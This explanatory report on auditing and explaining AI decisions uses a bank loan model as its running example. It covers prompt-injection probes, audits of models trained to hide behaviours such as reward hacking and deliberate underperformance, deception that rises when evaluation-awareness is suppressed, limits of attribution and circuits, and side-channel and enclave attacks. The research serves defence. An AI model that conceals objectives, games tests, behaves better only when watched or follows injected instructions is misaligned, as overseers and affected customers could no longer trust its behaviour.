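Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that a high score on the standard test is weak evidence that a probe detects the injection itself. They used AgentDojo, a simulation in which a model carries out tasks in banking, office, messaging and travel applications, and collected about 23,000 runs for each of six open models. The standard test compares moments when the model has just read an injection with other moments in the same runs. Probes scored 0.97 to 1.00. A formula based on seven numbers, such as the step in the conversation and the length of the latest document,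 scored 0.91 to 0.98 without using the model or the wording of the text, because the injections came at predictable moments and made the documents longer.

Kale and Vishwanath therefore tested the probes on closely matched harmless cases. They also trained new probes with clean versions of the attacked conversations and harmless text in the attack's formatting. The table gives the share of harmless cases flagged at a threshold of 0.5, as a median over the six models:

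| Harmless case | Standard probe | Probe with matched training |
|---|---|---|
| The same moment without the injection | 80% | 17% |
| A harmless notice formatted like the attack | 98% | 11% |
| A harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% |

The last row matters for the bank because payslips contain many lines such as "please keep this document for your records". Neither probe was trained on such instructions, and even the better one flagged a third of them. In a simulated stream where 1% of documents contained attacks, the standard probe sent 315,000 of every million documents to a second check, while the new one sent 74,000. At one second per check, these would take 88 hours and 21 hours respectively.

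A stricter threshold reduced the workload by flagging only 1% of normal documents in the training applications. At that threshold, the new probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the model, compared with 79% for the standard probe. Most of this gain came from a better fitting method, which reached 91% even with the standard data. In applications absent from the training data, the new probe caught 82% and the standard one 80%. A bank whose provider had trained its detector on e-mails and travel bookings can expect results closer to these lower figures on loan files. None of these tests included attackers who tailor their text to a particular probe.

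The bank can't run a probe on a closed model, but it can filter the payslips before sending them. Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple filter that uses only the text. It distinguished attacks from clean documents at least as well as their probe, but was much more sensitive to the choice of threshold. In new applications, it caught 87% of successful attacks when they set the threshold on that application's own traffic, but only 38% when they kept the threshold from the training applications. The bank would have to set the filter's threshold using its own files.

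According to Kale and Vishwanath, Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, by Anthropic's account, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These figures don't show how much the probes contributed, since training also makes models more resistant.

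### Auditing a model for a planted fault

A fault may also lie in the model itself. To test whether auditors would find one, researchers plant a fault and ask people who don't know what it is to look for it. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores in ways its developers hadn't intended, known as reward hacking, and then to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *AuditBench* also mentions a later exercise in which auditors who could only exchange text with the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

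Four teams are too few to compare auditing methods, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to admit it. They used four combinations of training methods for each behaviour, which produced 56 models. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

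With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to activations. It used another model to write many varied openings, had the audited model continue them, and gave the agent the results. Tools that read or changed activations helped less. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points on the models with the strongest training against confessing.

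Individual cases suggest why. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with it. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent noticed features for AI governance, asked about policy and discovered the bias in 8 of 16 runs. Two of the tools that didn't use activations led to success in 15 of 16. Another model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that only passed the tests. The autoencoder showed features for the format of programming problems, but the agent still asked general questions and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might have used the same evidence better, so these results don't establish the limit of what internal tools can do.

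Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, whereas a fault that arises in ordinary training may be more spread out. If the bank's model lowers applicants' scores for clinic payments, nobody planted that rule, so the success rates from these exercises probably overstate the bank's chance of finding it. However, the bank already knows where to look from its own deletion test, which is an advantage the auditors didn't have.

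### Internal analysis in system cards

Developers now include some of this work in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. In its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes experiments with sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations).

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, in which case the results are poor evidence of how it behaves with customers. To check for this, researchers look in the activations for signs that the model takes the situation for a test, even if it never writes this down, and then see whether suppressing those signs changes its behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has sections on suppressing these signs and on the effects of doing so. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*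 describes the same approach for a later model.

In Claude Opus 4.7, suppression increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in any earlier Claude model. Anthropic called the result moderately concerning but released the model in April 2026. This is the clearest case of internal analysis changing a developer's assessment, because the ordinary tests alone would have made the model look more honest. Some of the increase could be a side effect of altering the activations. Comparing the result with the effect of equally large random changes helps to show how much.

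Internal analysis can also support a suspicion raised by a model's behaviour. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview and found features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Features for concealment and manipulation were active in rare episodes when earlier versions of the model hid what they had done. If the labels are right, an innocent mistake is a less likely explanation for those episodes.

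A forum critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that Anthropic still underestimates how often its models recognise tests. It adds that the evaluating models come largely from the same family as the model they test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique concludes that the system card states some verdicts more confidently than the methods justify, but it doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. Outsiders can't settle the dispute by repeating the internal tests, because Anthropic doesn't publish the weights.

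## Limits on what any explanation of a large model can show

Some of the problems described so far could be reduced by better tools, such as sparse autoencoders that reconstruct activations more accurately, or by providers giving outsiders more access. Other limits are mathematical, and no tool can remove them while the assumptions of the proof hold. The bank should read those assumptions as closely as the theorem, because it may learn little about the network that refused the loan from a proof about every possible network.

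### Attribution scores and what-if questions

The customer might ask whether a higher income would have helped her. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that a large family of attribution methods, those that are complete and linear, can't reliably answer such questions. The family includes Shapley values and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for the baseline. A method is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

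A function of two inputs shows the problem. Suppose a model gives points for monthly income $x_1$ and subtracts 20 for each missed payment $x_2$:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=g(x_1)-20x_2$$

If the baseline is an applicant with no income and no missed payments, the two properties force the score for income to be $g(x_1)-g(0)$. The table gives $g$ for three possible models, with straight lines between the listed incomes:

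| Monthly income | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| €1,500 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| €2,000 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| €2,100 | 42 | 36 | 42 |
| **Attribution to income at €2,000** | **40** | **40** | **0** |

Income has the same attribution in models A and B, but with an extra €100 the customer would gain 2 points in A and lose 4 in B. Model C treats incomes near hers exactly as A does, yet its attribution for income is zero. The attribution compares €2,000 with €0, while she is asking what happens just above €2,000.

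The theorem extends this to more complicated models. Suppose someone sees only the attribution scores and must decide which of two behaviours the model has, such as "more income helps" or "more income hurts". Each behaviour has a worst-case chance of being recognised, which is the lowest chance across all the models in the class that have it. For any complete and linear method, these two chances add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves with 0.5 for each.

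The proof assumes that the class contains models that combine the behaviour in question with straight-line behaviour elsewhere, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size. It also assumes that the input can vary around the customer's value and that some of the baseline lies outside the range the question covers. Income fits these assumptions. A fact that is either in the file or not, such as the clinic payments, has only two values, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover it.

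Worst cases may be rare among models that people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested small networks trained on five tables of data, one of them about credit approval, and on three sets of images. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the tests. Plain gradients and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, did much better on some of the tables but not on the images. These networks were tiny compared with language models, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

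They also offer a way out, which is to query the model directly. Suppose the output can't change faster than some known rate $L$, and the question is whether it moves by at least $\varepsilon$ when one input rises by up to $\delta$. Then $n$ random tests detect such a change with a probability of at least

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never raise a false alarm. With $L=1$, a range of 5% and a threshold of 1%, five tests are enough for 92%. For ten inputs that can change together, the number rises to roughly 20,000. A language model is a poor fit for the assumption about $L$, since one added "not" can reverse its answer. But if the customer asks about €100 more a month, the bank can put that income in the file and rerun it, and the theorem is no obstacle.

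### The smallest explanation

A good reason for refusing an application would be short and enough on its own to determine the outcome. Computer scientists call a set of facts a sufficient reason if the output stays the same whatever else the file contains. If a missed payment and a low income are a sufficient reason for refusing a customer's application, nothing else in her file could have changed the decision.

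In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) worked out how hard it is to find such reasons. They compared decision trees, linear scoring formulas and neural networks, all with yes-or-no inputs:

| Task | Decision tree | Scoring formula | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the fewest changes that reverse the decision | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
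| Check that a given set of facts is a sufficient reason | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

"Fast" means that the running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. For an NP-complete problem, a correct answer can be verified fast, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every case. For a coNP-complete problem, only a counterexample can be verified fast. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than either. These problems are hard only if P ≠ NP, a conjecture that nearly everyone in the field believes but nobody has proved.

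With 20 yes-or-no facts, there are 15,504 possible sets of five. Checking one set by brute force means trying all 32,768 combinations of values for the other 15 facts, so checking every set takes about 508 million runs. That is feasible for a small classifier but not for a hosted service that charges for each run.

These results are about exact answers in the worst case, and the bank may need neither. It could hold the facts in one proposed reason fixed and rerun the file 300 times with the other facts varied at random. If the model refuses every time, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such variations would change the decision. This guarantee is statistical and depends on how the bank chooses the variations, but it requires only 300 runs of the model. Computational hardness is also an imperfect guide to how readable a model is. The table lists finding the smallest reason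 as NP-complete even for decision trees, which people generally regard as easy to read. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure captures what people mean by interpretable.

The same difficulty arises in searching for circuits inside the model, which are parts of a network that reproduce some behaviour on their own. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed many versions of this search in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. Finding a circuit below a given size that reproduces the output for a single input is NP-complete, and for all inputs it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The search remains hard even in shallow networks, or when it is enough to find a circuit close to the smallest size or to use a method that is right with high probability.

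A circuit often matches the model on the test examples but fails on others, partly because explaining the model's behavior on one input is different from explaining it on all inputs. For example, a circuit that reproduces the model's refusal of one customer's request may not reproduce its refusal of the next customer's.

The proofs concern simple feed-forward networks. Language models contain such networks in every layer, so the results apply to searches among their neurons, though perhaps not to searches among larger components. Trained networks could also have a structure that makes the search easier than the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. They are more hopeful about a weaker goal, finding a quasi-minimal circuit. Such a circuit may contain superfluous parts, but it has at least one part whose removal is known to break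 it, and a fast method can always find such a circuit for a given input.

According to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), the number of tests needed to find a quasi-minimal circuit grows with the logarithm of the number of components, but with the square if every part must be essential. For a million components, that is roughly 20 tests compared with a trillion. The widely used search program introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) takes an intermediate approach, going through the components one at a time and removing each one if the behaviour barely changes without it. Adolfi and colleagues argue that such programs produce interesting results because they are good at finding quasi-minimal circuits.

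Hadad and colleagues still call circuit discovery a central open challenge, mainly because most methods don't guarantee that the circuit matches the model beyond the examples tested. With circuits found by ordinary sampling, even minute changes to the input could break the match. Hadad and colleagues instead connect the circuit and the full network to the same input and use a verification program to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount, for any input in a continuous range. They have done this for standard image models, but doing it for a large language model would take much more work.

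Under standard assumptions about which computations are hard, cryptographers have proved that no efficient inspection can find certain kinds of behaviour planted in a model. A clean audit therefore can't rule out every hidden fault.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A toy network from Hadad and colleagues adapts easily to the loan. It has two yes-or-no inputs, clinic payments and a missed payment, and six parts that each output 0 or 1:

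| Part | Outputs 1 if the file contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | A missed payment |
| 2 and 3 | Clinic payments |
| 4 and 5 | Exactly one of the two |
| 6 | Never |

The network refuses the loan if an odd number of its parts output 1. Parts 2 and 3 cancel each other, as do parts 4 and 5, so the network refuses exactly when there is a missed payment. Part 1 alone behaves the same way. So do parts 2 and 4 together, because part 2 detects clinic payments and part 4 detects either clinic payments or a missed payment but not both, so combining them recovers the missed payment. Five circuits match the network on every file and would stop matching if any part were removed. Four of them process the clinic payments and one ignores them.

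The behaviour of real small networks often has more than one explanation too. Méloux and colleagues trained some on toy tasks and enumerated every candidate explanation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that they usually found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations.

Nobody can enumerate every circuit in a large model, but large models show signs of the same problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* examines groups of neurons in language models from three families. It uses two standard tests of whether neurons matter: setting them to zero and replacing their values with values from other inputs. The two tests gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a study in which a popular search method found markedly different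 circuits when researchers only paraphrased the prompts.

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. If it lets people predict or change what the model will do next, it is still useful when a second explanation does the same. Adolfi and colleagues similarly judge circuits by what they allow people to describe, predict or control.

This reply works well for an engineer who wants to fix a fault, but it is weaker when the explanation serves as evidence. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) considers explanations that a company files as a record, and finds that circuit evidence doesn't hold up under reasonable changes to the analysis. The alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so they can't all be treated as descriptions of the same mechanism. The paper also mentions two research teams that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour,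 and a third that found both partly right. A provider that can choose among defensible analyses could file one that doesn't show the clinic payments.

The five circuits in the toy network have no part in common, so a cautious analyst cannot report only the parts they share. There is also no single answer to whether the network "used" clinic payments. The bank can still establish the narrower point that adding or removing these payments never changes the toy network's decision, whichever circuit someone prefers.

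### Size and human time

At ten minutes per feature, labeling and checking all 30 million features in the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku would take 5 million hours, or about 3,100 years for one full-time employee. Explaining a single decision would also take a long time. Even after pruning, the graph for the customer's file might contain 140,000 features, and reading it at ten seconds per feature would take 390 hours, or nearly ten working weeks.

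Even much shorter explanations would overwhelm human readers. Nixon and colleagues analysed 6.12 billion requests, and spending one minute on each would occupy about 64,000 full-time staff for a year.

These limits have not been proven mathematically, and automation has already reduced the need for manual inspection. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) described manual inspection as a major obstacle and automated part of it. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a search method whose computation grows roughly with the square of the number of places it examines in the model. But when another model labels the features and writes the summary, the bank has to test that explanation too.

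### Chance, long files and agents

Random sampling limits what the bank can reconstruct. If each of a letter's 412 tokens had a 90% chance of being drawn, the chance of generating the same letter again would be about 1 in 7 billion billion. A provider could avoid this by recording its random numbers and reproducing the computation exactly.

Rare behaviour is harder to detect. If the model rejects 1 in 10,000 sound applications because of an odd phrase, a test on 100 random applications will miss the fault 99% of the time.

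Testing combinations of sentences takes far more computation as files get longer. Deleting the sentences of a 98-sentence document one at a time takes 98 runs, and deleting every pair takes 4,753. A million tokens might hold 50,000 sentences, which make 1.25 billion pairs, and each run would process almost the whole text again. ContextCite keeps the number of runs low by assuming that few sentences matter, but this assumption can fail when many weak signals add up to a refusal.

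When a model uses tools, the reasons for its output are spread over many steps. Suppose the bank replaces its single prompt with an agent, a system in which the model decides when to query a credit register, search the web or run a calculation. An explanation of the last step might correctly attribute it to a note the agent wrote ten steps earlier, without explaining why the agent wrote that note. If each step's explanation has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all the explanations in a 20-step run are right is only about 36%.

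Deletion tests also become harder to interpret. Without the clinic payments, the agent might never open the credit register, so the test would measure the effect of the payments together with everything the agent then did differently. That is still a real effect of the payments, but it doesn't show whether the payments themselves counted against her in the model's decision. If a web page has changed since the refusal, that change can also affect the rerun. The bank can avoid this by storing every tool's output and replaying it, but only when the agent repeats its original requests, because new requests have no stored output.

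### Explanations go out of date

Every method so far explains one set of weights. When the provider updates the model, it has to retrain or at least recheck the transcoders and probes, and the bank has to repeat its deletion tests.

The explanation may change even if the new model is no better or worse. Net pay and gross salary rise and fall together, so one version of a model could rely mostly on the first and the next version on the second, with equal accuracy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if equally good models can rank two inputs in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable from one model to the next, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of inputs. The proof is four lines long, and a computer has checked it. One way around this limit is to give up completeness and report the two inputs as tied, which would be sensible for net pay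 and gross salary.

If the customer appeals six months after the refusal and the provider has since replaced the model, tests on the new model can show whether it would refuse her today. To find out why the old model refused her, the provider would need to have kept its weights, and the bank would need the original file, the system prompt and any documents the software had added.

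## Encryption in transit and processing inside hardware enclaves

The customer could get a complete explanation of the refusal and still not know who has read her account history. On an ordinary service, encryption in transit ends at the provider's server, so the provider's staff could have read it. With an enclave, the data is instead decrypted inside hardware that even the provider isn't supposed to be able to read.

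### What ordinary encryption covers

When the bank's software connects to the provider, the two computers set up a TLS connection. They choose a set of algorithms, and the server presents a certificate, a signed document showing that its public key belongs to the provider. They then agree on a secret session key and use it to encrypt everything they send. In many services the TLS connection ends at a load balancer, a machine that distributes requests among other machines, and the text may travel on unencrypted.

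Encrypting stored files protects them if someone steals the disk, but not from anyone who controls the running service, because the service has to decrypt the files to use them. Courts can also gain access to data that a provider can decrypt. According to an Ars Technica report reposted by SoylentNews, a court ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve the logs of all ChatGPT users, including deleted chats and sensitive chats that businesses had sent through its API.

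### What packet sizes and timing reveal

TLS hides the content of a message but not its size. With the ciphers that most connections use,

$$\text{size(ciphertext)}=\text{size(plaintext)}+C$$

where $C$ is a small constant. This matters because many services stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model has produced it. Suppose $C$ is 100 bytes. A packet of 106 bytes then carries a token of six letters, such as "refuse", and a packet of 107 bytes carries one of seven, such as "approve". An eavesdropper who knew where in the answer the recommendation came could tell the two apart without breaking the encryption.

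Researchers have used such side channels in several ways. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes an attack that inferred the length of every token and used a language model to guess sentences that fit. Another attack used the time a model took to answer to infer the length of its output, and from that the category it had assigned to a text. A third exploited the cache. A request that begins like another user's recent request gets a faster answer, so an attacker sharing the machine can test guesses about what others have sent. Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) found leaks in speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts several tokens at once and a large model checks them. The number of drafted tokens the large model accepts depends on the text and affects the timing and size of the packets.

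McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, tested whether an eavesdropper could recognise the topic of a prompt. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 hosted models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted packets. They trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering questions, keeping 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

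Their main score is precision averaged over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A score of 100% means the classifier can find every target without a false alarm. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest result was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. Most of the information came from packet sizes, and classifiers that used only timing averaged about 70%. Scores for Google's Gemini models, which sent roughly 18 to 56 tokens at a time, were between 81.9% and 84.0%.

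McDonald and Bar Or also projected how the attack would perform if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering. For 17 models, it would find a fifth of these conversations with 100% precision, and for eight of those models it would find half. At those rates, a government could identify people who ask about a forbidden subject and almost never accuse the wrong person.

The precision figures need caution, however. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes them as projections limited by the amount of data. They seem to depend on about 2,340 unrelated conversations per test, a fifth of the total. At 50% recall, several models drop from 100% precision to exactly 10.5%, which is what a single false alarm in a sample of that size would produce. A precision of 100% therefore means that no false alarm occurred in the sample, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up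 to 13 per 10,000. At that rate, precision would be below 4%. On the other hand, accuracy kept rising as the researchers collected more training data, and they didn't test longer conversations, which may reveal more.

They tried three fixes on GPT-4o mini, a model that remained vulnerable to the attack:

| Fix | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Add text of random length to each packet | 97.5% | 92.9% |
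| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Insert fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the other models in that test. Fake packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic. By November 2025, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had deployed protections. According to CyberInsider's *Microsoft warns of Whisper Leak side channel on encrypted LLM traffic*, other providers had declined to act or hadn't responded since disclosure began in June. Microsoft considers the attack no longer a practical risk on its own service, although McDonald and Bar Or say better attacks could change this.

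The topic of the bank's requests is not secret, since anyone would expect its loan software to send loan applications. The outcome is more sensitive, and refusal and approval letters probably differ in length. The bank can turn streaming off, as Microsoft recommends, because nobody needs to watch the letter appear word by word. An eavesdropper would then see only the total size and the time taken, so padding every letter to the same length would remove most of the remaining information.

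### How an enclave handles a request

None of these fixes stops the provider from reading the payslips. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes how enclaves divide control: a cloud company runs the chip, the chip's maker secures it, and the customer controls the data. (The alternative of computing on data that stay encrypted, fully homomorphic encryption, is still far slower.)

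Intel's SGX uses an enclave to protect a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that stay inside the processor, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only ciphertext. Virtual machines are easier to use, but the user has to trust a complete operating system instead of a small library.

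Suppose the provider moves the loan model into such an enclave. Before any request arrives, the machine performs a measured boot, a way of starting up that leaves a record of the software. Each stage computes a hash of the next before running it, and the hardware updates a register:

$$r_{\text{new}}=H\bigl(r_{\text{old}}\,\|\,H(\text{next program})\bigr)$$

$H$ is a hash function, and the double bar joins two values end to end. Programs can add to the register but can't set it to a value of their choice, so a later program can't erase the trace of an earlier one. If the provider inserted a program that copied payslips, and the boot process measured it, the final value would differ from the expected one.

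The enclave then generates a key pair and keeps the private key. The hardware signs an attestation document that contains the measurements and, in a well-designed service, the enclave's public key. Certificates link the signature to the chip's maker. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write in *Confidential Inference Systems* that the whole scheme depends on keeping the hardware's signing key secret, because anyone who has it can forge the document.

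The bank's software checks three things before it sends any data, following the procedure in *OpenPcc* (2026), an academic design for a confidential service. The signature must come from a genuine chip. The measurements must match software that the provider has published, ideally in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed, so that the provider can't secretly run a different version for one customer. The public key the bank will use must be the one in the signed document. Without the last check, a dishonest provider could show the attestation of a real enclave, substitute its own key and read everything the bank sends.

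The two sides now need a session key that never crosses the network. A toy version of the exchange uses the public numbers 5 and 23. The bank picks the secret number 6, divides $5^6$ by 23 and sends the remainder, 8. The enclave's secret is 15, and dividing $5^{15}$ by 23 gives its public key, the remainder 19. The bank then computes $19^6$ and the enclave computes $8^{15}$. Both results leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 23, and this becomes the shared secret. An eavesdropper sees the 8 and the 19 but neither secret number. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secrets by trial and error. OpenPcc uses a version with elliptic curves, where the same search is infeasible.

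The bank encrypts the customer's file with a key derived from the shared secret. A relay run by another company can hide the sender's internet address, and a gateway passes the request to a machine with spare capacity, but neither can decrypt the file.

The processor decrypts the file inside the enclave, and the tokenizer splits it into tokens. The model runs on a separate chip, a GPU, so the processor encrypts the data again before sending it, and the GPU decrypts it on arrival. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confidential LLM Inference* that Nvidia's H100 leaves the data unencrypted in the GPU's memory and doesn't protect the fast links between GPUs. Its successor, the B100, encrypts both.

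The letter returns to the bank encrypted with the session key. In OpenPcc, the machine wipes the prompt and the KV cache before the letter leaves. This stops anyone from recovering the prompt from the cache later, but it also means the cache can't be reused to save computation. The enclave doesn't hide packet sizes, so a streamed reply would leak information through them, as it would from an ordinary server.

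### What attestation proves

Attestation shows which code is running and on what kind of chip. It covers the model's weights only if the measurements include them, and it can't show whether the model's answer is sound. Inside an enclave, the loan model would still refuse the customer because of her clinic payments and draft the same misleading letter. A payslip with a hidden instruction to recommend approval would also work just as well, and OpenPcc explicitly excludes such attacks from its threat model.

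The code can also have faults that attestation doesn't reveal. The security company Trail of Bits audited Meta's system for running AI features on WhatsApp messages before the system launched. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several vulnerabilities that compromised message privacy, all of which Meta has since fixed. The auditors warn that any input the hardware doesn't measure can become a weakness. For example, if the hardware measured the main program at start-up but not a settings file, an operator could use that file to switch on logging without changing the attestation.

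Even a complete measurement is only a hash, which identifies a program but does not show what it does. If the approved program stores every prompt, the attestation will still confirm that this program is running. Someone has to read the code to discover the storage, so the value of an attestation depends on what the provider publishes.

### What outsiders can check in each service

An attestation is least useful when nobody outside the company has seen the program. If the provider publishes the compiled program, experts can examine it for faults. An attestation is most useful when the provider publishes source code that anyone can compile into exactly the same program, with the same hash.

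| Service | What outsiders can check | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | That the running software matches images in a public log | Apple's certification of its own hardware, and source code that is only partly public |
| Google Private AI Compute | Attestations, but neither source code nor the finished programs | Google's software and its attestation of its own AI chips |
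| Meta Private Processing | Attestations and a published audit | AMD, Nvidia and Meta's changes since the audit |
| Confer | The source code, and that the service is running it | The maker of the enclave hardware |
| OpenPcc prototype | The source code, a rebuilt copy of the program and attestations | Intel and Nvidia |

Much of the information on Apple and Google comes from a survey in *OpenPcc*, which grades existing designs on seven properties and gives its own system full marks on all seven. Its verdicts on rivals aren't neutral, and they are sometimes inconsistent. *OpenPcc* criticises Google in the text for certifying its own hardware, but credits it in the table with separating these roles. Google combines AMD processors with its own AI chips, so both statements may be partly true. The survey's main criticism of Apple seems fair. Anyone can inspect what Apple runs, but Apple makes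 the chips, certifies them and operates the service, so an insider could undermine every check at once. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper is missing from the table because it describes a design rather than a service that people can use.

Meta extended its system in 2026. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) describes a text-only chat feature that runs in enclaves on AMD and Nvidia chips, and a planned feature that will let people ask Meta AI about a WhatsApp conversation. Code Like Girl's *How WhatsApp Built Cloud AI Without Breaking Its Biggest Promise?*, by a former WhatsApp engineer, explains that the phone receives the server's key and a fingerprint of its software before sending anything. But Meta also makes the app that checks them. A bank can write its own software to do this, but few WhatsApp users could.

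Confer is a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal. It encrypts stored conversations with a key that stays on the user's devices, so a court order served only on Confer should produce only ciphertext. Constantin (2026), in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*, reported in November that Marlinspike was still running Confer and that he opposes AI companies' surveillance of their users.

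### How much enclaves slow a model down

Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 models with and without enclaves and compared their speed:

| Setup | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| One Intel processor, SGX | 4.8–6.2% |
| One Intel processor, TDX | 5.5–10.7% |
| Two Intel processors, TDX | 12.1–23.8% |
| Two Intel processors, SGX | Up to 230% |
| One Nvidia H100 GPU | 4.4–7.5% |

On a GPU, a letter that normally takes ten seconds to generate would take less than one second longer. The slowdown generally shrinks when the chip handles more requests at once or longer inputs, because it then spends a larger share of its time calculating rather than starting tasks and moving encrypted data. Retrieving documents, such as the pages of the bank's lending policy, was 6% to 7% slower inside TDX.

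For small batches of short requests, an H100 GPU enclave cost up to twice as much per token as an Intel CPU enclave. The CPU's cost advantage disappeared at batches of 128 requests and shrank quickly as inputs grew, so it probably wouldn't hold for loan files of several thousand tokens.

These figures are for models that fit on one chip, or at most two processors. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion weights would fill at least 18 of the 94-gigabyte GPUs that Chrapek and colleagues rented. H100 enclaves can't use their fast links safely, so the data have to pass through the processors. This limited transfers between machines to 3 gigabytes per second, compared with 40 without the enclave, and encrypting the network connection can add up to 90% overhead. The loss for a large model on H100s could therefore be many times higher than the figures in the table. Newer chips remove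 this obstacle, though encrypting their memory will add its own overhead.

A confidential service must also produce and check attestations. *OpenPcc* reports that its steps add less than 10% to the GPU time per request, measured with an 8-billion-weight model. Storing a signed attestation for reuse reduces the time spent on attestation to a few milliseconds per request. The hardware causes a further slowdown, so the total could exceed 10% even for a small model.

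### Two attacks on enclaves

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) reports that they extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's current enclaves with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the server. SecurityWeek explains that an attacker can also use the stolen attestation keys to compromise Nvidia's confidential computing on GPUs.

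Stealing an attestation key is worse than stealing one customer's data, because the thief can sign a statement that the approved software is running in an enclave when an ordinary server is reading every payslip. All three of the bank's checks would succeed until the chip's maker learned of the theft and revoked the key.

Intel and AMD both replied that such attacks are outside the scope of what their products protect against. Intel maintains its position on two earlier physical attacks in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD announces no plans for a fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Their reply is consistent with their documentation, and a guarded data centre keeps most attackers away from the machines. But Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail*, a conference poster on their attack, that enclaves have moved from personal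 computers to servers. The people with physical access are then the operator's own staff, and the enclave is supposed to keep the operator out.

The gap also matters to the model's owner. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a report by RAND, a US research organisation, that recommends using enclaves to protect the weights of dangerous models from the most capable thieves. The report requires those enclaves to resist physical attacks, which Intel and AMD say they don't promise for theirs.

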